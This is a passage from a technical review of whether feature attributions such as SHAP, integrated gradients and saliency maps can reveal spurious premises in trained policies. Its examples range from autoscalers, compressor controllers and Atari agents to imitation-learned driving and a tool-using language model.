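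For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 half the time and +0.8 the other half. The attribution is 0.36a − 1, and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is about 31% of the time. This rate depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline of +0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. With a single baseline of −0.8, which is much farther from the input, they disagree about 31% of the time.

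The researchers then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 examples. They checked if the attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output.

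SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on image data.

The test of direction was harsher than necessary because it treated a larger attribution as evidence that increasing the feature raises the output, regardless of the baseline. With integrated gradients and an average baseline, this rule fails even for a linear model, because the attribution's sign reverses for every reading below average. The researchers also tried a baseline with every feature at its minimum, which avoids the problem because no reading can be lower. It generally did better, but was still often close to guessing. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against ignoring the baseline than against checking which side of it a reading is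 on. The theorem applies to both, since it allows any rule for interpreting the attribution.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients because both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey therefore misdescribe the theorem when they summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

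The theorem covers what an attribution alone guarantees across every policy in a rich class. It does not show that training often produces policies like D, and it may not apply to an engineer who has other information. If she knew that the score either always rises or always falls with utilization, she could conclude from an attribution of +0.4 at 10%, against a baseline of 50%, that it falls. Knowing only a limit on how steeply the score can change wouldn't help, because the proof still works under such a limit.

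Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much else a person must know about a model for an explanation to be informative. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. For decision trees, which reach an output by testing one feature at a time, SHAP is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep but informative if their depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if both the gradient and the rate at which it changes are limited.

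Günther and colleagues prove that, with minor exceptions, if a single explanation is uninformative for one of these rich classes, so is any finite number of them. The function can match each explanation by changing in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. This result applies to the averages over hundreds of decisions in the cloud study. But the proof concerns what a person can rule out with certainty, and the researchers leave open whether many explanations could make some functions very unlikely. They accept that attributions are useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

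The positive results guarantee less than they might seem to. An informative explanation has to rule out something, but it may not rule out the wrong direction. Policy D's score is almost as simple as a straight line, with only two straight pieces between 0 and 50% utilization, yet the attribution of +0.4 still suggests the wrong direction. An engineer would have to know that the score doesn't reverse direction between the baseline and the reading to infer the direction from the attribution.

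Another response is to remove the distant baseline. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) vary the features randomly around their actual values and measure how much the output varies. A feature gets more credit if fixing it at its actual value reduces this variation more. Two policies that behave identically near the actual state then get the same attributions, whatever they do far away.

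This method shows that utilization matters to policy D at 10%, whatever the score is at 50%. But variance is calculated from squared differences, so it doesn't show whether the score rises or falls with utilization. If utilization varies around 10% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the variance of the score is (2 × 0.02)² = 0.0016 for both D and E. Utilization gets −0.0016 in each case, and the minus sign means only that fixing utilization reduces the variance. An engineer could use the method to decide whether a feature matters locally, but she also needs to know the direction of its effect.

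### Features that move together

Correlated features raise a different problem, because there are two ways to handle a missing feature when computing Shapley values. Suppose an autoscaler receives two CPU readings that are always identical, and utilization is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The policy uses only the first reading and scores removal as 1 minus that reading. At 10% utilization the score is 0.9. The average score is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two readings must add up to +0.4.

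Conditional Shapley values take the correlation into account. If only the second reading is known to be 0.1, the first must also be 0.1, so the score is 0.9. Either reading alone raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning the other adds nothing, so each gets +0.2.

To calculate marginal Shapley values, the program draws a missing reading from its overall distribution, whatever the other reading is, which breaks the correlation between them. Knowing the second reading then leaves the average score at 0.5, so the first gets +0.4 and the second gets 0. The program has to run the policy on states that can't occur if the readings are always identical, such as a first reading of 0.7 and a second of 0.1. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

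The table adds two more policies that give the same score whenever the readings agree.

| Removal score | Conditional: first reading | Conditional: second reading | Marginal: first reading | Marginal: second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − first reading | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 1 − second reading | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 1 − average of the two | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Conditional values depend only on what a policy does in states that occur, so they can't distinguish the three policies. If low use and night always coincide in training, they also can't distinguish the night-time policy that relies on low use from the one that relies on the clock, because each feature gets half the credit under both. An engineer looking for a spurious premise couldn't tell from these values which feature the policy uses.

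A premise states what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, so marginal values are the better match. Sundararajan and Najmi also give practical reasons to prefer them. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three, but conditional Shapley values still gave credit to the other seven. They also show that if every reading in a dataset is unique, as is common for continuous features, conditional values computed directly from that data give every feature the same credit, because any one reading identifies its row and the other readings add nothing. Treating nearby readings as equal reduces this problem, but the result depends on how near they have to be.

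The case for conditional values is that they avoid impossible states, where a network's output may be arbitrary because nothing in training constrained it. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional values for reinforcement learning, although their framework allows either kind. They prove that filling in missing features this way approximates the original policy's action probabilities with the lowest average squared error possible for a policy that sees only the known features. Conditional values therefore measure how much each feature tells an observer about what the policy will do, and a feature can tell an observer a lot even if the policy never uses it.

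Günther and colleagues make a related argument against marginal values. If two features are always equal, changing what a policy does when the features differ can change its marginal attributions without changing its output on any state that occurs. They prove that marginal values are then uninformative even for simple step functions whose average output is zero. Their definition of "uninformative" concerns outputs on realistic data, but an engineer asking which of two CPU readings a policy uses wants to know what it does when the readings differ, as they might if one sensor failed.

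Whether she should change correlated features separately or together depends on why they are correlated. Use and the time of day are correlated because of the workload. A busy night is unusual but possible, and is the state the designers are worried about, so she can change them separately. Average CPU utilization and its 90th percentile are connected by definition, so she should change them together, as with a contrasting baseline. Treating the two identical readings as one feature in this way gives the pair +0.4 with either kind of Shapley value.

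Correlation also makes rankings unstable when engineers retrain a model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if two correlated features have equal effects, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks the other higher. In experiments with equal effects, the ranking flipped about half the time, however strong the correlation. When the effects differed by 0.10, it still flipped 48% of the time with one version of SHAP and 34% with another. The paper proves that conditional values have the same problem when effects are equal. (Its experiments used a software package that only approximates the theoretical method.)

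This instability isn't necessarily an error when checking a particular policy. One training run may produce a policy that uses the first CPU reading, and the next may produce one that uses the second, so their marginal attributions should differ. The engineer therefore can't assume that a premise she confirmed before retraining still holds afterward.

### When one feature affects another

Causal Shapley values also account for the effects that features have on one another. If the engineer fixes one feature, the features it influences change in the calculation, but the features that influence it do not.

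Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared causal and marginal Shapley values for a learned robot-arm policy in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*. The arm pushes or pulls a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs, including three joint angles, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current angle. They specified that the joint angles influence the distances, and that the distances influence the lever's angle. They then examined three of the policy's decisions on the real arm, one each during a push, a grasp and a pull.

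Causal values generally credited the joint angles more, and marginal values credited the distances more. During the pull, the distances received over half of the marginal credit for three of the policy's four outputs. The contrast was sharpest during the grasp, when the lever's angle had the most credit of any feature under marginal values and the least under causal ones. Remman and colleagues found the causal result curious, since the lever's position should be very important for grasping it. They suggest that the causal method passed some of the lever angle's credit to features earlier in the order.

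The paper concludes that causal values can agree better with human intuition. This agreement is weak support for using causal values to check premises, because such a check is also supposed to test the designers' intuitions. The software also forced the researchers to include influences they knew were false, such as joint angles affecting how far the gripper is open.

Causal and marginal values measure different things. Suppose an autoscaler's policy uses only utilization, u, and scores removing a machine as 1 − u. With the same traffic, doubling the number of machines roughly halves utilization, which makes removal more likely. Causal values therefore assign the number of machines a nonzero attribution, although the policy never uses it as an input. Marginal values give it zero. Causal values are useful for predicting what would happen if someone added machines, but a claim about which inputs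 the policy acts on requires marginal values.

### Suppressor variables

A policy can also have a good reason to use a feature that, by itself, carries no information about the right action. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a suppressor variable as one that is statistically independent of the prediction target but improves the prediction when combined with other variables.

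Suppose an autoscaler's CPU reading includes both visitors' requests and low-priority backups, which run at times unrelated to traffic and give way to visitors when necessary. A separate reading shows how much of the CPU the backups are using. The best measure of demand is the difference between the two readings, so a good policy might score removal as

1 − (total CPU use − backup use).

If total use is 50% and backups account for 20%, visitors need 30% and the score is 0.7. That is 0.2 higher than the score at a baseline of 60% total use and 10% backup use. Total use and backup use each get +0.1, so backup use receives half the credit even though it gives no information about how many visitors there are.

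In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for how popular methods behave in a simple classification problem with two features. When the features share correlated noise, most of the methods attribute importance to the suppressor. A later paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), argues that such methods can't answer causal questions because they can't distinguish suppressors from features with a real connection to the outcome. It lists gradients, integrated gradients, and both conditional and marginal SHAP among the affected methods.

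When the aim is to identify the policy's premises, though, crediting the suppressor is correct. The policy does rely on the backup-use reading, and changing that reading alone would change the score. But the engineer may misread why the policy relies on it. She might conclude that backups reduce demand, or that the policy has learned a spurious premise and shouldn't have the reading at all. Removing the reading would make the policy worse, because the policy could no longer tell visitors' requests from backups. Before calling an unintended premise spurious, she should check whether the feature corrects another feature.

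It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that the effect may vary considerably between fields, and recommends testing attribution methods on realistic simulated data with known right answers. Autoscaling already has simulators, so designers could build a workload with a known suppressor and check what attribution it receives.

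### Direction in a compressed-air controller

Bezold and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence to check whether their controller for industrial air compressors responds in the right direction. The largest version controls three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory. Its inputs are the pressure in the storage system, a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the current output of each compressor. On a representative day of factory data, it used about 4% less energy than the existing controller.

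The researchers first ran the policy on constructed states. They held pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the policy increased output as demand rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor, but with three it included jumps, which the researchers attribute to additional compressors starting up.

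They then computed gradients at 800 random states. Pressure had the largest average gradient in every version of the system, usually followed by the first forecast value. Because they averaged absolute values, the results do not show direction. Keeping the signs would have given the local direction at each state with no extra computation.

SHAP values gave a broadly similar ranking, but the researchers also plotted each SHAP value against the reading that produced it, using 120 test states and a baseline of 1,024 random states. Low pressure had large positive attributions, high pressure had large negative ones, and the points lay close to a straight line. The line for forecast demand sloped the other way. Separate charts for nine combinations of low, medium and high pressure and demand showed the same pattern.

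Plots like these show more than a single attribution does. For policy D, with a baseline of 50%, the attributions at utilizations of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% are +0.2, +0.4, +0.6 and 0. An engineer who plotted them would see that the attribution peaks at 20% and that any drop in use below that counts against removal. For policy E, the attributions at the same utilizations are +0.6, +0.4, +0.2 and 0, which fall as use rises. Both policies have an attribution of +0.4 at 10%, so an engineer who saw only that value could not tell them apart.

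This works because utilization is the only feature, so the difference between two attributions equals the difference between two scores. Günther and colleagues note that for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a marginal SHAP value equals the feature's own function minus its average, so the plot has the same shape as that function. The original theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns a single attribution. Its extension to many attributions still applies, because a sufficiently flexible policy could do anything between the plotted points. In practice, a smooth trend makes a large departure between neighboring points less plausible, but this is an assumption about the policy.

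Interactions between features are a more ordinary risk. If an autoscaler responded correctly to utilization by day and in reverse at night, the night points would lie off the main line. With only 120 states, an engineer could mistake a few such points for noise. Plotting day and night separately would reduce this risk. In the compressor study, the points for pressure lie close to a line, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend much on the other readings in the states tested.

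When Bezold and colleagues varied pressure over time and held demand constant, the SHAP values for pressure stayed positive throughout. Based on the earlier plot, they should have been negative whenever pressure was high. The two results are compatible if pressure stayed below its average in this test, but the paper doesn't address the difference.

They also computed SHAP values for a policy after only five rounds of training, and found that the output of one compressor ranked highest. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But a barely trained policy may depend on an arbitrary feature, in which case the attributions would be right. If engineers trust attributions only when they look physically sensible, they will dismiss the ones that could reveal a bad premise.

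The runs on constructed states are the study's best evidence of direction. They record the policy's output directly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries of this kind for the same reason. The runs show how the policy responds to forecast demand at five pressures within a range of 0.4 bar. The evidence of how it responds to pressure comes mainly from the SHAP plots, supported by the differences between the five curves.

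The features for the compressors' current output had small attributions, but Bezold and colleagues caution that they may still be important. The attributions may also understate these features' influence because the researchers computed SHAP values for the sum of the policy's outputs for all the compressors. If a reading made the policy raise one compressor's output by 0.3 and lower another's by 0.3, the sum wouldn't change, and the reading would get an attribution of zero.

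## Spurious premises found in trained policies

None of the studies of resource controllers described so far confirmed a spurious premise by experiment. The confirmed cases come mainly from video games and language models, and in most of them the researchers planted the misleading cue. These cases show how easily a policy can pick up a spurious premise, but they are weaker evidence that an engineer could find one without knowing what to look for.

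### Copying an expert's habits

Imitation learning trains a policy without reward, using recordings of what a human expert, such as a driver or operator, observed and did. The simplest form, behavioral cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation, much as a classifier predicts a label.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how a policy can learn a spurious premise. In its example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. A network whose images leave out the dashboard has to rely on the road, and it drives well. The policy with more information does worse because it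 treats an effect of braking as the cause.

An autoscaler that learned from a human operator's logs could make the same mistake. Suppose each log entry includes the number of machines shutting down, which updates as soon as the operator gives the command to remove one. A policy that removes a machine whenever this number is above zero would match the logs perfectly, but once in control it would never remove anything, because the number would stay at zero until it gave the command.

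Similarly, a policy can wrongly rely on the expert's previous action. Suppose that in 1,000 minutes an operator removes machines in ten separate five-minute bursts, one machine a minute, and otherwise does nothing. A policy that repeats the operator's last action is wrong only in the first minute of each burst and the minute after it ends, so it matches the operator 98% of the time. When the policy runs on its own, it repeats its own last action instead, so it starts by doing nothing and never removes a machine.

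De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations in five standard tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong, with and without the previous action added to the observations. The policies that had the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy that had it predicted the expert's actions better in recordings it hadn't seen, but played worse.

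They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. When the two policies drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. The collision counts varied widely, but the policy without the history also did better on the other driving measures.

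Held-out recordings don't reveal the problem because the expert was in control when they were made, so the misleading correlation holds in them too. Reinforcement learning corrects some of these mistakes, since a policy that waited for the brake light before braking would crash during training and lose reward. A spurious premise survives trial and error if it keeps working while the policy is in control. For example, a policy may learn to remove a machine at ten because traffic always drops then.

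To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its features hidden, which amounts to 2ⁿ policies for n features. They run some of these policies and record the rewards, or they ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. They use the results to estimate how much each feature helps or hurts, then keep the policy that sees the best subset. The estimate assumes that a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which other features are visible, which could be false for a policy that needs two features together.

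*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified environments with a deliberately added cue. Its method targets only the previous action, which makes the problem easier, and works from recordings without running the policy during training.

Researchers are still working on causal confusion in robots. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot could use the bowl to locate the cup, and it would grasp the cup every time until someone moved the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to prevent such mistakes by using data on where people look to guide training.

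*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Its examples include driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each problem has needed its own fix, and no one has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches, which is expensive.

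The paper also notes that one group rejects causal confusion as the explanation and instead blames a shift in the data, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The two explanations are hard to separate by watching a policy fail, since under either one it would do well on recordings and badly on the road. An intervention would help, such as switching on the brake light in an otherwise familiar image. If the policy then brakes, it depends on the light, even if it also has other faults.

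### A hint planted in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues built Atari policies with a spurious premise to see whether saliency maps would reveal it. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, and the brightness of these pixels encoded the most probable action of a strong expert policy. They then trained new policies to predict the expert's action, which a policy could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game.

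Control policies were trained the same way, except that their hint pixels were random and therefore useless. The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when all the policies scored at or above human level. They couldn't tell the two kinds of policy apart by watching them play. The saliency maps, which show how much the policy's output changes when part of the frame is blurred, clearly distinguished them in all three games.

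The researchers also surveyed 31 students. The students watched videos of two policies playing Breakout, one trained with real hints and the other with random ones. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps added. Each time, they said which policy had the more robust strategy:

| | Policy with real hints | Control policy | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
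| Video with saliency | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

Fifteen students chose the policy that took its answers from real hint pixels on the screen when they had only video, and 8 did when they had saliency maps. Asked what that policy mainly looked at, 67.7% named the ball when they had only video, and the same percentage named the hint pixels once they had the maps. Several said they changed their minds because the policy was watching "the green dots".

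The survey is small, and every student saw the plain videos first, so some may have changed their answers simply because they had a second look. Even with the maps, about a quarter preferred the policy that depended on the hints. Greydanus and colleagues note that the maps sometimes also highlighted the ball.

The experiment is a favorable test for saliency maps. The researchers planted the hint, so they knew what to look for and where. The hint appeared in every frame, in a fixed place away from the action, and revealed the whole answer. The researchers also had control policies, which an engineer with one trained policy would not have. The policies learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that training on reward would have produced the same premise.

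An engineer who already suspected that the policy relied on the hint could test this without a saliency map. She could set the pixels to indicate "move left" when the ball was on the right and see which way the policy moved.

### Web searches triggered by a tag

Yang and colleagues trained a language model to use web search and Python, and it acquired its spurious premise from the reward. They started with an open 7-billion-parameter model and used reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an unnecessary search was not penalized.

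In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the math problems. The cue was the web-index tag described earlier, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction about how to format the answer. No cue affected whether a search was needed, but factual questions usually benefit from a search, so the cue and searching were correlated throughout training.

After training, the researchers gave the model math problems with and without the cue. Their measure is

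effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

The two versions of a problem differ only in the cue, so a consistent difference in how often the model searches must come from the cue. This dependence counts as spurious here if searching also gives the model no advantage in getting the right answer. The dependence doesn't have to make the model perform worse.

They used math problems from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems. The table gives the search rates with and without the cue, and the difference in percentage points.

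| Cue in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% and 2.7% (+19.9) | 40.1% and 0.9% (+39.2) |
| Answer format | 23.4% and 1.7% (+21.7) | 9.5% and 0.0% (+9.5) |
| Reference tag | 9.5% and 1.8% (+7.7) | 21.3% and 1.2% (+20.1) |

Models trained on the same questions without cues searched at most 1.8 points more often when a cue appeared, so the effect came from training, not from the wording alone. The web-index tag hardly changed the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

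In the reverse experiment, the researchers put cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the math problems but not on the factual questions. This time the cues had little effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. The largest effect was 5.2 points, and a model trained without cues showed effects of up to 5.3.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the model can use the tool well. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. If they are right, a policy would become more prone to spurious premises as it improves.

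The programming cues might also have failed because they were a poor match for the tool, so the researchers swapped the cues. Putting the search-like cues on the math problems still didn't increase Python use beyond that of models trained without the cues. Putting the programming cues on factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, raised the search rate on math problems by at most 3.5 points. The programming cues had accompanied the factual questions as reliably as the search-like ones had, so the correlation alone wasn't enough, and the cue also had to suggest searching.

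The swap is fairly convincing evidence that meaning plays a role. The evidence for the role of competence is weaker, because it comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways. The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences could be due to chance. The finding about meaning may not apply to an autoscaler trained from random weights, which starts with no learned associations with clocks.

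They also varied how reliably the answer-format cue accompanied questions that needed a search. On DeepMath, the cue's effect was 21.7 points when the match was perfect, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and 0.0 at 70%. They leave open whether other cues and larger training runs would show the same threshold. In the autoscaling example, low use and nightfall coincide every day, so even an 80% threshold would not protect against a spurious premise.

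To remove the effect, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate on math problems by at most 0.2 or 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with the web-index tag rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

The reason this worked is unclear, because the training data contained no math problems with the cue. The model may have learned to judge whether a question needs a search, or just to search less, including on factual questions. The study reports search rates under the penalty only for math problems, where both explanations predict almost no searches.

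A similar penalty would punish an autoscaler for removing machines when use is high. But if use is never high at ten in the evening during training, the policy that relies on the clock would never incur the penalty. The designers would have to add busy nights to the training workload, and then the ordinary reward would discourage the mistake without the penalty.

Yang and colleagues found this premise by intervention, without computing any attributions. The method was simple because they knew which words to remove.

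### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a real policy usually has no planted cue to look for. The most direct evidence on whether attributions help in this situation comes from image classifiers, which take no actions, so the results apply to policies only by analogy.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs. To make a classifier rely on a spurious cue, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and measuring how often it switched to the cue's class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time. Clean classifiers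 switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The researchers compared four attribution methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients. When a classifier relied on a visible cue, such as the tag or the stripes, its attributions highlighted that cue in images that contained it. The attributions were less effective at revealing the blurred background.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. Attributions can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so she would have to notice something else odd in the attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of classifier's attributions on ordinary images, and found that no method could conclusively identify the classifiers that relied on a cue.

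Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag even when the classifier was clean. Some of these alarms may reflect a real but weak dependence, since the tag can shift a clean classifier's output without changing its answer. An engineer would still be wrong to conclude that the tag drove the classifier's decisions.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. None of the explanation methods helped unwarned participants detect the problem. Only one method helped those who were warned, and only when the cues were visible. It measures the classifier's response to a concept the user names in advance. The attribution method in the study didn't help either group.

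The students in the Atari survey did better, but they had an easier task. Every frame they saw contained the hint, and they could compare the suspect policy with a clean one. Participants in the classifier study had to judge whether a model was fit for use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well different explanation methods detect unknown spurious correlations, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be effective.

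Comparing many attribution maps might reveal a pattern that a person would miss in any single one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a map for each image and groups similar maps. Each group should represent a different way of reaching a decision. If applied to an autoscaler's decisions to remove capacity, SpRAy might put those attributed to low usage in one group and those attributed to the clock in another.

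In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on five image datasets. In most of their experiments, they selected 1,000 images so that a spurious cue matched the label 98% of the time in at least one class. They then checked whether SpRAy could separate the images with the cue from those without it.

It worked very well on synthetic pictures in which the cue was the brightness of the background. It did much worse when the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photos of faces. In one version of that dataset, it picked out 30 non-smiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only 20% did. When the cue was a person's gender and the task was to recognize blond hair, the researchers couldn't get usable groups.

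Even the successes took a lot of work, because automatic grouping almost never gave usable results. The researchers plotted the maps and drew the groups by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the cue could have reproduced the results.

SpRAy did find cues that Delzer and Bender hadn't planned. In a dataset of tissue samples, the intended cue was a difference in color between two hospitals. SpRAy instead grouped together a few images that had a black bar across part of them and all belonged to the same class. In the blond-hair dataset, it often grouped photos by background color. An engineer would want to find unsuspected cues like these, although the study did not test whether they changed the classifiers' answers. They also made the intended cue harder to find, so finding one spurious premise does not show that it is the only one.

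An engineer may also suspect that a classifier relies on a cue without knowing what the cue looks like. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, even though doctors generally can't say which features reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this case, which compares the classifier under test with two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. For each network, the method ranks the regions of the image by their attributions. The tested classifier may be using the attribute if its ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced classifier's ranking is.

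On photos of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the resulting scores tracked how strongly the attribute was associated with the correct answer in training. Achara and colleagues therefore don't need to see the cue, but they need to name the attribute and have labels for it. The comparison is also correlational, and two networks could rely on the same region of a scan for different reasons.

An autoscaler with thirteen named features avoids some of these difficulties. The clock has a value in every state, so an engineer can't overlook it as she could a tag that appears in only some images. She can also check each feature without first guessing which one is spurious. A premise that involves a pattern across many inputs is harder to anticipate. For example, a convolutional policy in the cloud study, with its 105 inputs, could have learned to respond to a specific sequence of readings.

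### Unplanted premises in game policies

Greydanus and colleagues also examined policies trained on reward, with no hint pixels. Their Pong policy beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top, but the saliency maps suggested that while the ball approached, the policy's output depended on little besides the position of its own paddle. They concluded that it had memorized a sequence of moves that worked because the game is fully predictable, and that it would not cope with a different opponent.

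This would be a spurious premise that nobody planted, but the policy's memory could also explain the maps. The researchers blurred only the current frame, and a policy that had tracked the ball over the previous frames would hardly need to see it in this one. The ball's saliency would then be low even if the policy depended on the ball. Changing the ball's course or replacing the opponent would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

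Saliency maps also helped explain why some policies scored poorly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained policies seemed to follow the corridors they had cleared and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further by measuring attributions throughout training and testing what they found. They labeled the objects in a set of game frames, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks in Breakout. They added up the attributions of the pixels in each object and averaged the totals over the frames to get each object's share of the policy's attention. They computed the attributions mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each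 layer in turn, working backward to the input.

They use the same frames throughout training, so a change in an object's share must come from a change in the network. This avoids a weakness of the cloud study, which didn't report whether its snapshots used the same observations.

One study compared four training algorithms on Breakout: PPO, DQN, A2C (an actor-critic method) and QR-DQN (a variant of DQN). In all four, attention first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for PPO and A2C. QR-DQN still finished with about 400 points, much like PPO and A2C, so the scores didn't reveal this difference.

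The researchers then changed the color of the bricks, which has no effect on how the game works. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while PPO and A2C played about as well as before. Changing the color of the score display and the wall made no measurable difference to any of the four. The attributions had shown that two of the algorithms relied heavily on the bricks, but it took an intervention to show that they relied on the color.

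This is probably the best example here of using attributions to find a spurious premise that nobody had planted. The result also held with three other attribution methods, a check that many interpretations of saliency maps have not had.

In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that had no effect on the reward. The trained policies still gave it some attention. In trials where a policy could reach only one of the balls, the policies mostly went for the ball that earned points but sometimes for the useless one. Swapping the colors of the balls didn't change their preferences.

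The evidence is weaker for a simulated arm that learned to press colored buttons. A screen showed which color to press, and the buttons never moved. The policies relied more on readings of the arm's position than on vision, which suggests they had memorized where the buttons were. New policies trained with buttons that moved by up to about 10 centimeters gave the buttons more attention.

The comparison shows that training with moving buttons changes what policies learn to use. It doesn't test whether the original policies could have coped with moved buttons. The new policies also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average instead of 76.4, so the two groups differed in performance as well as in what they used. A more direct test would move the buttons for a policy trained with fixed ones and check whether it still reaches for the old positions.

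Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires labeling objects in advance. An unlabeled cue gets no separate share of the attribution, however much the policy relies on it. If they had applied the method to the policies with hint pixels, they would have had to label the top of the screen to see the hint's share. An autoscaler's features already have names, so engineers could measure each one's attribution on the same fixed set of states throughout training. If the clock's share rose while the score stayed the same, they would know to test the policy on a busy night before deploying it.

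## Testing a premise by changing the situation

Suppose an attribution gives low utilization most of the credit for a policy's decision to remove a machine. An engineer can then predict that the policy would have kept the machine if the machines had been busy. This prediction is only a hypothesis, because an unsuitable baseline, a correlated feature or a score that reverses direction can make an attribution misleading. To test it, she has to make the machines busy and see what the policy does.

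### Claims based on saliency maps

Researchers often don't test the hypotheses they form from saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about a learned policy's behavior. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the policy was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behavior. Only 3 claims had further experimental evidence. For one, this was more saliency maps from more runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers changed the image, for example by adding an object to check whether the policy had memorized the scene.

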